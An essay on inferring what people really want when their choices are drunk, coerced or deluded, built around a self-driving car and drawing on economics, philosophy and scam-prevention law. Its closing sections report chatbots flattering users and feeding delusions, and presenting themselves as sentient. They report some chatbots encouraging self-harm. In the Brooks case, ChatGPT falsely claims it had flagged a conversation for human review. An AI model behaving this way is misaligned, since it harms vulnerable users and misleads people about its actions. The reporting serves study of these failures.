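Even *C. elegans*, a nematode worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons, can make choices that satisfy GARP. The worms ate a larger share of the better of two bacterial foods as that food became relatively more plentiful. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* includes a proof that a chooser can't violate GARP if its share of a food never falls as it becomes relatively more plentiful. A simple response to food concentration is enough to meet this condition, without any reflection. But *Irrational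 behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms were inconsistent at some doses of three odours, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

People's choices also stay consistent under impairments that affect other abilities. Drichoutis and Nayga had 178 students make 60 budget choices while holding either one digit or eight in memory. The eight-digit group did worse at demanding reasoning tasks but was just as consistent. That group recalled its number after only 37% of the budget choices, so some students may have stopped trying to remember it. In *Sleepiness, choice consistency, and risk preferences*, people tested at the wrong time of day for their body clock were as consistent as others but took more risk. Hunger made no detectable difference to consistency in *Objective Physiological Measurements but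 Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*.

Consistency may be robust, or the tests may be too blunt to detect the differences that matter. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) retested 148 people with 40 choices in each version of a task. The reliability of Afriat's index was between 0.43 and 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. They attribute this mainly to how little people differ from one another, and warn that it makes links between a person's score and their other characteristics hard to find. That would include a link with the blood alcohol of people tested in a bar.

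The evidence is still enough to reject the simple policy of lowering $\beta$ for every passenger who has been drinking. At $\beta = 0.1$ the car models orders as nearly random, but people well above the driving limit don't choose nearly at random. The better studies find effects such as impatience and a pull towards whatever is salient, which would make a drunk passenger ask for the wrong place consistently. A car that only lowered $\beta$ would refuse the first few requests, but as they continued it would infer that the passenger really did want the bar.

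None of this covers severe intoxication, because laboratories give only modest doses. *Dose-Related Effects of Alcohol on Cognitive Functioning* (Dry, Burns and colleagues, 2012) was designed to compare doses, and its highest average alcohol level was 0.10%. Volunteers at that level can read instructions and work a mouse. A passenger at 0.25% may be slurring, forgetting the start of a sentence or drifting in and out of sleep. For them, a very low $\beta$, or the mixture likelihood used for a falling arm, could well be right.

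### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Suppose now that a car, or an economist, has a full record of what someone chooses when sober and when drunk, and that the two conflict. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) to rank options without first deciding which choices are the real ones. They describe each choice by the menu $X$ and by a condition $d$, such as the time of day, the wording of the question or the number of drinks. Write $C(X,d)$ for what the person picks. Then $x$ beats $y$ only if the person never picks $y$ when $x$ is available:

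$$x \,P^*\, y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{for every } (X,d) \text{ in which } X \text{ contains both } x \text{ and } y$$

Someone whose choices look like this gets one ranking and one gap:

| Menu | Sober | After four drinks | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisky or water | Water | Whisky | No ranking |
| Taxi or driving home | Taxi | Taxi | Taxi beats driving |

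The gap means that this person's drunk and sober choices conflict, not that whisky and water are equally good for them. A friend who relied on the rule would have no grounds to interfere with the choice of drink, but could book the taxi because the person chooses it both drunk and sober.

The rule can't rank options in a circle, however muddled the choices. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the person would never pick B when A is available, C when B is, or A when C is. Offered all three, they could pick none of them, yet they have to pick something. So a planner can always find at least one option that nothing else beats.

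The rule's main weakness is that it requires unanimity. If someone drives home even once while a taxi is waiting, the rule no longer ranks the taxi above driving. A Boltzmann chooser with $\beta = 1$ who values the taxi 4 more than driving will drive on 1.8% of nights, and has only a 16% chance of never driving in 100 nights. The rule therefore ranks fewer options as a noisy person's record of choices grows.

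### Suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel address this by removing suspect choices before applying the rule. They count a choice as suspect if there is evidence that something went wrong in making it. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which we don't take as evidence that they want to be hit by a car.

Removing choices can add rankings but never undo one, since an option that the person never picked in the full record is also one they never picked in part of it. Removing the drunk choices ranks water above whisky, but by the same rule, removing the sober choices instead would rank whisky above water. The case for either ranking therefore depends entirely on the reasons for removing one set and not the other.

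In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim set a demanding standard for disregarding someone's choice. There must be evidence that they misunderstood their options, for instance because they failed to notice a feature, misremembered a fact or misjudged the consequences. There must also be another available option that they would have picked had they understood. It isn't enough that the choice looks unwise or that they chose differently on another day. Bernheim thinks people are the best judges of what they care about for its own sake but can be wrong about how to get it.

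By this standard, drunkenness alone doesn't make a choice suspect, even if a car could detect it perfectly. The passenger forgot about the flight, which is a good reason to set aside the request for the bar, and the gambling experiments show that alcohol does cause such lapses of attention. Greater impatience is different, because a passenger who remembers the flight, expects to feel terrible at the airport and still wants the whisky has not misunderstood anything.

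A drunk person's request to drive could be suspect because they misjudge how drunk they are. Corazzini and colleagues asked drinkers to estimate their own blood alcohol. Before the tasks, the drinkers overestimated it, guessing 0.072% against a measured 0.060%. About half an hour later they slightly underestimated it, guessing 0.049% against 0.056%. In this small group, the feeling of being drunk faded faster than the alcohol did. Someone who decides to drive because they feel sober again has misjudged their blood alcohol, which a breathalyser can check.

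The standard therefore requires examining a drunk person's choices one at a time, which is laborious. Hospital staff do something similar when a drunk patient refuses treatment. Discarding every choice made above some blood alcohol level would be much simpler, but it would also discard sensible choices, such as taking a taxi, asking for water or asking a driver to pull over before being sick.

### Cue-triggered addiction

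In an earlier paper, *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), Bernheim and Rangel used evidence about the brain to argue that using an addictive substance in response to a cue can be a mistake. They argue that these substances disrupt the system that learns to forecast pleasure. After repeated use, a cue such as a familiar street or the clink of glasses can set off an impulse to use that is far stronger than the resulting enjoyment would justify.

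In their model, a person is in either a "cold" mode or a "hot" mode. In the cold mode they weigh everything properly, including the risk of slipping into the hot mode later. In the hot mode they use the substance whatever they would otherwise prefer. If cues trigger the hot mode with probability $p$, the chance that they use it is

$$p + (1-p)\,x$$

where $x$ is 1 if they would use it in the cold mode and 0 if they would not. The probability $p$ depends on how addicted they are and on where they choose to go.

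Suppose a passenger who is trying to stop drinking would lose 5 by having a drink. They can ride home past a favourite bar, which triggers the hot mode half the time, or take a detour, which triggers it a tenth of the time but loses them 1 in extra travel time. The direct route is worth −2.5 and the detour −1.5, so the passenger takes the detour. If the bar triggered the hot mode only a fifth of the time, the direct route would be worth −1 and the passenger would take it. This is like Beth's detour round the donut shop, except that Beth would have eaten the donuts because she valued them highly at that moment, while having a drink in the hot mode does not reflect a valuation.

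People sometimes pay to restrain themselves. In a field experiment with cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, over a third of the men chose payments that depended on arriving sober over unconditional payments that were higher than the most they could earn by staying sober. Even the men who came sober every day gave up about a tenth of a day's income by choosing this way. An older economic theory, in which addicts consistently carry out their long-term plans, cannot explain this choice. Both Bernheim and Rangel's model and hyperbolic discounting can, so the choice is better evidence of a conflict than of any particular mechanism behind it.

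The model also implies that sober choices can be mistakes. The mistake it describes is the decision to have the first drink, which an addicted person can make while sober. A car that followed every order from a sober passenger would therefore follow an order based on that decision. The 2004 account also doesn't show by itself that a fourth drink is a mistake for someone who isn't addicted and went out planning to have four.

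### Sugden's objection

Robert Sugden has long argued that this whole way of correcting choices assumes too much. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux say it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has coherent preferences, but the shell distorts how they are expressed, and the economist's job is to work out what the agent wanted. The three argue that psychologists have learned a great deal about the shell but have found nothing that amounts to an agent inside it.

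"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" discusses a cafeteria customer who picks whichever comes first on the counter, cake or fruit. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, the customer might go on choosing differently at different counters, because liking cake more when it is right in front of you is not an error of reasoning.

Someone deciding whether to drink more whisky might think mostly about the next morning when sober, but about the friends at the table when drunk. Correcting every false belief in both states may still leave the sober and drunk selves in disagreement, with no third version of the person to decide which is right.

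Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that correcting someone's mistake doesn't require a complete rational agent inside them. People correct each other all the time without a theory of the inner self, by pointing out that a train has been cancelled or that a bottle contains bleach. Bernheim defends the 2009 rule by arguing that it never assumed coherent preferences. It allows for judgements that people form on the spot and that vary with the setting, and it leaves options unranked where those judgements conflict.

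Both replies justify narrow corrections, such as the one for the forgotten flight, which is like the cancelled train. They don't justify deleting all drunk choices, which requires some reason to think the sober passenger speaks for the whole person. When the only problem is that a person chooses differently drunk and sober, Bernheim and Rangel's rule and Sugden's objection lead to much the same result, with whisky and water left unranked.

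Sugden proposes giving people as many opportunities as possible and leaving them responsible for how they use them, rather than asking which preference is real. This works well for a cafeteria, which can stock both cake and fruit, but a car can drive towards only one destination at a time, even if it can keep both available for a while.

### Drinking in order to choose

Some people drink because they want to make the choices they make when drunk. For example, a shy passenger is invited to a party by someone they have liked for a year. They know that if they arrived sober, they would turn round at the door and go home, so they drink two glasses of wine and an hour later ask the car to take them to the party.

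Deleting the drunk choice would leave a record in which the passenger avoids parties. But the passenger was sober when they decided to drink the wine, and they drank it so that they would make the request that followed. If the options are whole evenings rather than single destinations, the passenger chose "two glasses, then the party" over "no wine, then home" while sober. The conflict is then between two sober choices, the plan made at eight and the retreat that the passenger would make at the door, so a breath test does not help resolve it.

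Such a plan also has limits. A passenger who meant to have two glasses of wine, then go in and say hello, may have had six and may now be asking for a former partner's house on the other side of town. The wine is a reason for the car to honour a request that fits the plan, but no particular reason to honour this one. To distinguish the two, the car would need to know why the passenger was drinking, and people seldom say so unless they leave instructions before they start.

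## Choices made under coercion

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make things worse for them if they refuse. For example, a passenger may ask to be taken to a bar because someone in the next seat has threatened them. A breath test would not help here, because the passenger is sober and may be thinking more carefully than on any other ride.

### Threats, offers and baselines

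Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes physical coercion, which controls a person's body, from coercion that works through the person's own choice. If a companion forces the passenger's hand onto the stop button, the passenger has not acted, whereas a passenger who asks for the bar out of fear has acted intentionally.

Most later work on coercion by threat starts from an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out in simplified form, a companion coerces the passenger into not going home if:

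- the companion aims to stop the passenger choosing to go home;
- the companion tells the passenger that going home will have a consequence that makes it the less attractive option;
- the passenger finds this credible;
- the passenger does not go home, partly to make that consequence less likely.

Threats and offers have the same logical form, since a robber and a salesman both propose one outcome if a person hands something over and another if they don't. Nozick distinguishes the two by a baseline, which is what would normally happen without the proposal. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, and he makes refusing worse than that. Someone selling holidays is making an offer because customers who refuse are no worse off than the baseline, since people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one.

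Coercion also differs from other influences that could lead the passenger to ask for the bar:

| Influence | Example | What the request shows |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A friend mentions that a good band is playing there | The passenger wants the bar, knowing the facts |
| Manipulation | A friend lies that everyone is waiting there | What the passenger would want if the lie were true |
| Undue influence | A carer the passenger depends on keeps pressing | Perhaps only that the passenger finds it hard to refuse the carer |
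| Coercion | A companion threatens to hurt the passenger for going home | The passenger prefers the bar to an injury |
| Hard circumstances | A flood has closed the road home | The passenger prefers the bar to being stranded |

Philosophers disagree about whether the baseline for telling threats from offers is what people expect to happen or what morally ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Nozick uses the baseline the recipient prefers, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

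Alan Wertheimer and others define coercion in moral terms. For Wertheimer, a threat proposes to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces them only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. This explains why "sleep with me or I will fire you" seems coercive and "do your job or I will fire you" does not. Opponents reply that a police officer who legitimately threatens to shoot an armed man is also coercing him. David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* argues that coercion is fundamentally wrong because it undermines freedom, and that this can be explained without a moral baseline. Zimmerman thinks offers can coerce too, as when an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat.

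The dispute over whether a proposal is a threat or an offer matters a great deal for blame and consent, but less for inferring preferences. In either case, a slave who does the task shows that he prefers it to a beating. To work out what he wants, an observer needs to know what he expected to happen if he refused. The moral baseline becomes important when a machine has to decide whether to help the person who set the terms.

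### What giving in reveals

Someone who hands money to a robber is choosing between losing the money and being injured. If $r$ is the victim's reward function, then, allowing for error, the choice shows that

$$r(\text{lose the money}) > r(\text{be injured})$$

An observer who doesn't know about the robber will assume that the victim could have kept the money safely, and infer that

$$r(\text{lose the money}) > r(\text{keep the money})$$

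A victim who hands over money under threat of injury would rather lose the money than be hurt. Nearly everyone would, so an observer who infers this learns very little. An observer who infers instead that the victim likes giving money away is wrong about which options the victim had, as with the threatened passenger's request for the bar.

The correct inference requires the victim to stay calm enough to weigh the threat. Many people do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but others panic. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt imagines a man, Jones, who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. A stubborn Jones ignores the threat. A terrified Jones forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. A reasonable Jones would have given in to the threat, but acts for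 his original reasons.

Only the terrified Jones acts because of the threat. So even a car that detected a threat could be wrong to disregard the order that followed. If the passenger had asked to go to the bar before the companion got in, that earlier request would still be good evidence of where the passenger wanted to go. Frankfurt admits that it would usually be very hard to tell which reason moved the reasonable Jones.

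Frankfurt later developed an account of desires about desires. His example, explained in lecture notes from Pomona College, is an unwilling addict who wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. When he takes the drug, he does something he wants to do, yet he can truthfully say that he takes it against his will.

In 1973 Frankfurt applied this idea to threats. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), he thought that a threat coerces someone only if it makes them act from an irresistible motive that they would prefer not to be moved by. Someone who hands over a wallet because it is sensible to do so is under duress but is not coerced in Frankfurt's sense. Few philosophers use the word so narrowly, but one of his examples shows where the inference about the robber fails. A man with a pathological terror of bees gives in to a threat of being stung, although he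 thinks that accepting the sting would be more reasonable. His giving in does not show that he prefers it to the sting, all things considered.

Frankfurt also compares two men who avoid a road, one because someone threatens to start an avalanche there and the other because an avalanche is about to fall naturally. He sees no difference in how freely they act. Their choices are equally good evidence of what they want. But a self-driving car has to treat the two cases differently, because someone making threats can watch what the car does and respond.

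### Adding the threat to the model

Suppose that the passenger asks to stop at a cash machine at two in the morning and withdraws a large sum. The car's software is linked to the passenger's bank account and records the withdrawal. Before the stop, the chance that someone is threatening the passenger is 1%. Threatened passengers make such a withdrawal with a probability of 0.5, and other passengers with a probability of 0.001. Writing $T$ for a threat and $W$ for the withdrawal, Bayes' rule gives

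$$P(T \mid W) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.83$$

A threat was unlikely beforehand, but it explains the withdrawal 500 times better than an ordinary night does.

A system that omits threats has to explain the withdrawal in some other way. Suppose that 1 in 500 unthreatened passengers needs a lot of cash that night, that half of these withdraw it, and that no other unthreatened passenger does. This gives the 0.001 probability of withdrawal for unthreatened passengers. The system will then assign probability 1 to the passenger having needed cash, when the true probability is about 0.17. It might start suggesting the cash machine on other late rides.

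The result depends heavily on how common threats are. If 1 passenger in 1,000 is under threat, the probability of a threat after the withdrawal is 0.33. If 1 in 10,000 is, the probability is below 0.05, so a car that raised the alarm after every such withdrawal would nearly always be wrong, and false alarms also do harm.

Economists read the Boltzmann model as allowing for reasons that the observer can't see, but they usually assume that these reasons vary independently across options and occasions. A threat favours the same option every time the coercer is present, so observing more of these choices would only make the system more confident in the wrong explanation.

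### Inferring hidden constraints

Some researchers infer hidden limits on a person's choices from the choices themselves. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as inferring the unstated constraints that experts respect in their demonstrations. The method in Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with a description of the task and looks for the constraints that would make the observed behaviour most likely. For a route $\xi$ that the constraints $C$ allow, the Boltzmann model becomes

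$$P(\xi \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi'))}$$

Each constraint removes routes from the sum, so the remaining routes become more likely. The constraints that best explain the person's behavior are therefore the ones that rule out routes the person had good reason to take but never took.

For example, a car's model might give a passenger a 70% chance of choosing the motorway, 20% the river road and 10% the back streets. The passenger takes the river road five times in a row, which has a probability of 0.00032 under the model. If something rules out the motorway, the chance of the river road rises to two-thirds on each trip, and the probability of all five rises to 0.13, about 400 times higher. The car could infer that something is keeping the passenger off the motorway without knowing what it is.

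The calculation works because the car already has a measure of how much the passenger would otherwise like each route. If it had to learn that too, a simple liking for the river road would explain the passenger's choice equally well. A threat differs from a rule because it attaches a penalty to an option without removing it, and it may apply only when a certain person is watching.

Treating the limits on a victim's choices as rules to learn is also dangerous. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) found that constraints learned from one agent could carry over to others with different bodies or goals. This is useful if the constraint is to keep off the pavement, but a car that learned from a controlled passenger never to drive to their sister's home would be enforcing the controller's rule.

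### Signals that a coercer can see

Asking the passenger whether they are safe would give the car almost no information. The companion can hear the question and the answer, so a threatened passenger will say yes about as reliably as a safe one.

Duress codes are meant to solve this problem. Clark and Hengartner (2008), in *Panic Passwords*, define a panic password as a covert message sent over a channel the coercer can observe. They assume the coercer knows how the system works, watches every entry and can force the victim to log in repeatedly.

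The familiar scheme gives a person one normal password and one panic password. It suits an office alarm, where the panic password opens the door and silently calls the police. An intruder who wants to avoid any alarm gains nothing by forcing the victim to enter both passwords, since one of them calls the police. But the intruder can make the victim write down both and then choose one at random, which avoids the alarm half the time.

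The scheme fails at a cash machine that dispenses marked notes for a panic password. A robber who wants some unmarked notes can force the victim to make two withdrawals with different passwords, one of which must be genuine. Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever someone uses two different passwords within a short time, because locking it after the panic password alone would reveal to the robber that the victim had used it.

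Locking the account works only if the coercer has to leave soon. An employer or an intrusive partner can wait until the account reopens, or keep the victim locked out. Against persistent coercers, Clark and Hengartner suggest giving the victim a practically unlimited supply of panic passwords. The simplest version treats everything except the real password as a panic signal, but then every typing error raises a false alarm. They therefore want a rule that is easy to remember under stress and leaves many entries invalid, so that most typing errors don't raise an alarm.

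A spoken code in a car could be far stronger evidence than a withdrawal. Suppose that 1 passenger in 10,000 is under threat, that half of them use the code, and that other passengers say it by accident once in a million rides. Once the code is spoken, the probability of a threat is about 0.98. The car would also have to appear to behave normally, because if it turned round or locked the doors, the companion would know that the passenger had called for help. It could keep driving towards the bar while silently alerting someone. The absence of the code would be poor evidence of safety, since half of the threatened passengers in this example never use it.

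In a survey of 281 people, *The password you hope you never use* found support for such codes in critical public systems and in personal accounts such as banking. But bank customers can use a code only if they know they need help.

### Customers who defend the fraudster

In 86% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2024, victims mostly sent or withdrew the money themselves, according to The Star's *Singapore passes bill that lets police control bank accounts* (2025). The account holder logs in with the correct password and confirms the payment. Many of these victims are manipulated rather than coerced. They believe they are making an investment or helping someone they love, so the bank is wrong about what they believe. Others send money because a caller posing as a police officer threatens them with arrest, which combines a false belief with a threat.

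A Singapore law that took effect in July 2025 lets police order banks to restrict a person's transactions if they have reason to believe that the person will send money to a scammer, hand over cash or borrow for the scammer's benefit. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Protection from Scams Bill passed to empower Police to issue restriction orders* (2025) explains that an order gives police more time to convince the person that they are being scammed. Police issue orders only as a last resort, after persuasion has failed, according to China Daily's *Singapore's new anti-scam law empowers police to restrict suspected victims' bank access* (2025).

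Singapore's police had issued only 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). One ended because police judged the person no longer at risk, two ended on reaching the legal limit of five extensions, and nine remained in force. Ten of the 12 people asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and police approved the requests. There are too few orders to show how well they work, but they suggest that changing a victim's mind can take months.

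For these orders, the police need evidence about one payment and its likely recipient, rather than knowledge of what the victim wants in general. Some of that evidence comes from outside the victim's own behaviour. A car usually has much less evidence about a destination such as a bar, because a bar is not on any list of known fraudsters.

### Chatbots and controlling partners

A person under someone else's control may ask an AI system for help giving in. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) wrote a request in which a woman asks for a letter to her boyfriend. He wants to track her phone and got upset when she at first refused. She wants the letter to apologise, take all the blame and promise to do what he says. They sent versions of this request to seven chatbots in nine languages and scored 3,528 replies.

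In every language, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter. The other five systems varied widely by language. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined 84% of the time in English and 2% in Chinese, and Qwen 3.6 Flash declined 96% and 25% of the time. The boyfriend's excuse also mattered in some languages. In Hindi, the five less consistent systems described the tracking as control 83% of the time when he said he wanted to protect her, but 40% when he said an ex had cheated on him. Because only the language or the excuse changed, these differences can't reflect what the woman wants.

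The scoring treats outright refusal as the best response, which is open to question. If the woman expects violence that evening, a letter may be the safest of her bad options, and asking for one is sensible. Chang and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by noting that they also gave credit for affirming her right to decide. But they did not formally consult survivors, and they tested only single messages, so a chatbot had no chance to ask what would happen if she sent nothing. Asking that, or describing the boyfriend's behaviour as control, would also leave a record on a phone that he might check.

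People often reveal only gradually that someone is controlling them. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with mental health support workers to write everyday conversations containing five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The signs appeared either all in one message or spread over 21 messages. Four of six chatbots responded significantly more weakly to domestic abuse when the signs were spread out, and the same was true for depression and psychosis. Across all three, these four chatbots met the support workers' standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs appeared together and 3–6% when they were spread out.

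The support workers themselves almost never lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out. Domestic abuse professionals also judge risk from a pattern, because one request to share a location may be harmless but twenty restrictions on where someone goes are not. A car that assessed each ride separately would also miss such a pattern. But if the car kept a record of a passenger's movements to detect control, a controlling partner might demand to see it.

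### Wants formed under control

The woman in Chang and colleagues' scenario says she now realises she was wrong to refuse. She may be saying it for her boyfriend's benefit, but she may also mean it, because people under this kind of control often come to blame themselves for resisting. If she means it, adding the threat to the list of options will not fully correct the inference, because the control has also changed what she wants.

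Philosophers and economists use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that adjust to limited options. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. He distinguished this unconscious process from deliberately learning to be content with what one can have. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it would reverse if the missing option became available.

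Amartya Sen used the idea to criticise measuring welfare by how satisfied people say they are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows reported poor or indifferent health, although the widows were generally more deprived. A system that learned from these answers would direct medical help to the men. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), proposed judging people's situations by a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, such as living a healthy life and moving about freely, whether or not they ask for them.

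Nussbaum's approach protects people who have learned to expect little, but it could also lead an outsider to dismiss wants that a person has thought about and endorses. Some preferences that look adaptive are ordinary choices among poor options. A woman who accepts low pay without complaint may want more but know that she would lose her job if she complained. In that case, she stays silent for the same reason that a robbery victim hands over money, and she would ask for more if it were safe.

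A machine could test whether someone is being coerced by making an option safe and seeing whether they take it, for example by letting them turn off location sharing without anyone else finding out. But someone who has been punished for such choices may not believe it is safe. The test also can't show what the person would have wanted if no one had controlled them. A passenger threatened for the first time tonight has years of earlier rides that show where they like to go, but someone who has been controlled since childhood may have no such record and may have had little chance to find out what they like.

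## Confused and delusional users

Confused or deluded passengers can speak freely but are wrong about what is happening, unlike threatened passengers, who usually know what is happening and can't say so. Their goal is often ordinary, such as getting home or warning people of a danger, and only their beliefs about how to reach it are wrong.

### Ignorance, confusion, delusion and unusual belief

Suppose a passenger is 99% sure their family still owns a house, and a relative shows them papers proving the family sold it. An ignorant passenger, who never heard about the sale, drops the belief. A confused passenger, such as one with dementia, may accept the papers and ask for the house again an hour later. A deluded passenger decides the papers are forged.

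The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", a definition that Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, adopt. A small change to Bayes' rule captures the idea:

$$O_{\text{after}} = O_{\text{before}} \times L^{\,w}$$

Here $O$ is the odds on the belief, $L$ is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false, and $w$ is the weight the person gives to evidence. If the papers are 1,000 times more likely after a sale than without one, $L$ is 1/1,000.

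| State | Weight ($w$) | Belief that the family owns the house, after seeing the papers | An hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Confusion, with the papers forgotten | 1 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Delusion | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An unusual but sane belief doesn't require a low $w$. A passenger who believes a dead grandparent watches over the house can accept that the family sold it and still believe the grandparent watches over it, because sale papers aren't evidence either way about spirits ($L = 1$).

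Stubbornness alone is a poor test of delusion, since many healthy people largely disregard evidence against their favourite diet. Clinicians also consider how much the belief distresses the person and affects their behaviour, and whether others in their community share it.

CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user who had an ordinary wish for a partner but waited for someone who never came. It is useful to ask what she would still want if she knew the truth. She would still want a partner, but she would not want to keep waiting for this one.

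Some delusions produce much more dangerous wants. One man in Moore and colleagues' study believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wanted to kill its staff. That want depended on the false belief, but he could still have acted on it.

### The house the family sold

A passenger with dementia who asks for the old house could want several different things.

| What the passenger wants | If the car goes to the old house | If the car goes to the present home |
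|---|---|---|
| Somewhere safe and familiar | Strangers open the door | Right, if the present home feels familiar |
| A particular person who used to live there | The person is gone | The person may not be there either |
| To see the house and garden again | Right | Wrong |
| To get away from where they are now | Helps for a while | Wrong, if they have just left home |

Taking the request literally helps only the passenger who wants to see the house, and perhaps the one who wants to get away. The obvious guess, that "home" means where the passenger lives now, fails in other cases. The passenger may also not be confused. People with dementia can know that a house has new owners and still want to look at it from the street, and a car with their diagnosis on file might overrule a sensible request.

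Suppose the car gives the four aims probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Acting on the most likely one would be wrong 60% of the time. Hearing the request again wouldn't help, because all four aims lead to the same words. Asking who will be there could help, and the passenger can answer without knowing what year it is. If 80% of passengers who want to see a particular person would name someone, and 10% of other passengers would, then a name raises the probability of that aim from 0.3 to 0.77.

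If the person the passenger names died decades ago, neither trip will give the passenger what they want, though a call to a living relative might come closer. Correcting the belief can be cruel, because a confused person may grieve as if hearing of the death for the first time, and then forget. Going along with it means deceiving someone who might once have objected strongly to being deceived, so their earlier wishes matter too.

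### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

A chatbot can help create a user's false beliefs, whereas a car only has to interpret its passenger's. In May 2025, Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in a delusion that grew out of conversations with ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands, and ChatGPT urged him to contact the US National Security Agency. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, and describes the case in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

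Given those beliefs, Brooks's aims were admirable, because someone who really had found such a weakness ought to report it. He needed help checking whether the discovery was real, but ChatGPT kept encouraging him.

A chatbot's enthusiasm about a user's discovery is not evidence that the discovery is real if the chatbot would have been enthusiastic either way. But suppose a user starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that their discovery is real, and treats each enthusiastic reply as twice as likely if it is real as if it isn't. After ten replies, they will be 91% sure. Their $w$ is normal throughout, and their only mistake is about how the chatbot works.

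When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. Its replies stated that it had flagged the conversation for human review as a high-severity incident, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he complained again, the team suggested giving bad replies a thumbs-down. According to Adler, OpenAI's own safety tools had repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so part of the failure was that these flags did not lead to help.

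### Conversations and medical records

Brooks's case can't show how common such spirals are or what features they share. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used a language model to mark which messages showed each one. The model matched the researchers' majority view in 78% of a sample of 560 decisions.

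The model marked delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or agreed with the user. In 37.5%, the chatbot described the user or their ideas as having grand significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The paper gives conflicting figures, 17% and 33%, for how often chatbots responded to violent thoughts with encouragement.

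After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as others. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to talk about romance. The study can't separate these explanations. It also has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Jared Moore, the lead author, told Dupré (2026) in an interview for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that the chatbots appear to feed these spirals, "or at least play a role in" them.

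Medical records give a better idea of how often doctors see the problem. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (Bergson and colleagues, 2026) searched notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for words such as "ChatGPT". Three raters then read the notes of patients with psychosis. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) gives the results from the version of the study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* that October. Of 215,712 people who received mental health care over more than three years, 28 had psychosis that the raters linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

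In the first group, 61% were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% in the second. The raters judged that the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse in 64% of the first group's cases and had rarely set off new ones. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them. They may therefore turn to a chatbot because they are becoming ill, and some might have become just as ill without one.

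Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible. The months after its release make up 57% of the study period, so about 16 cases would have appeared in them even at a constant rate, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

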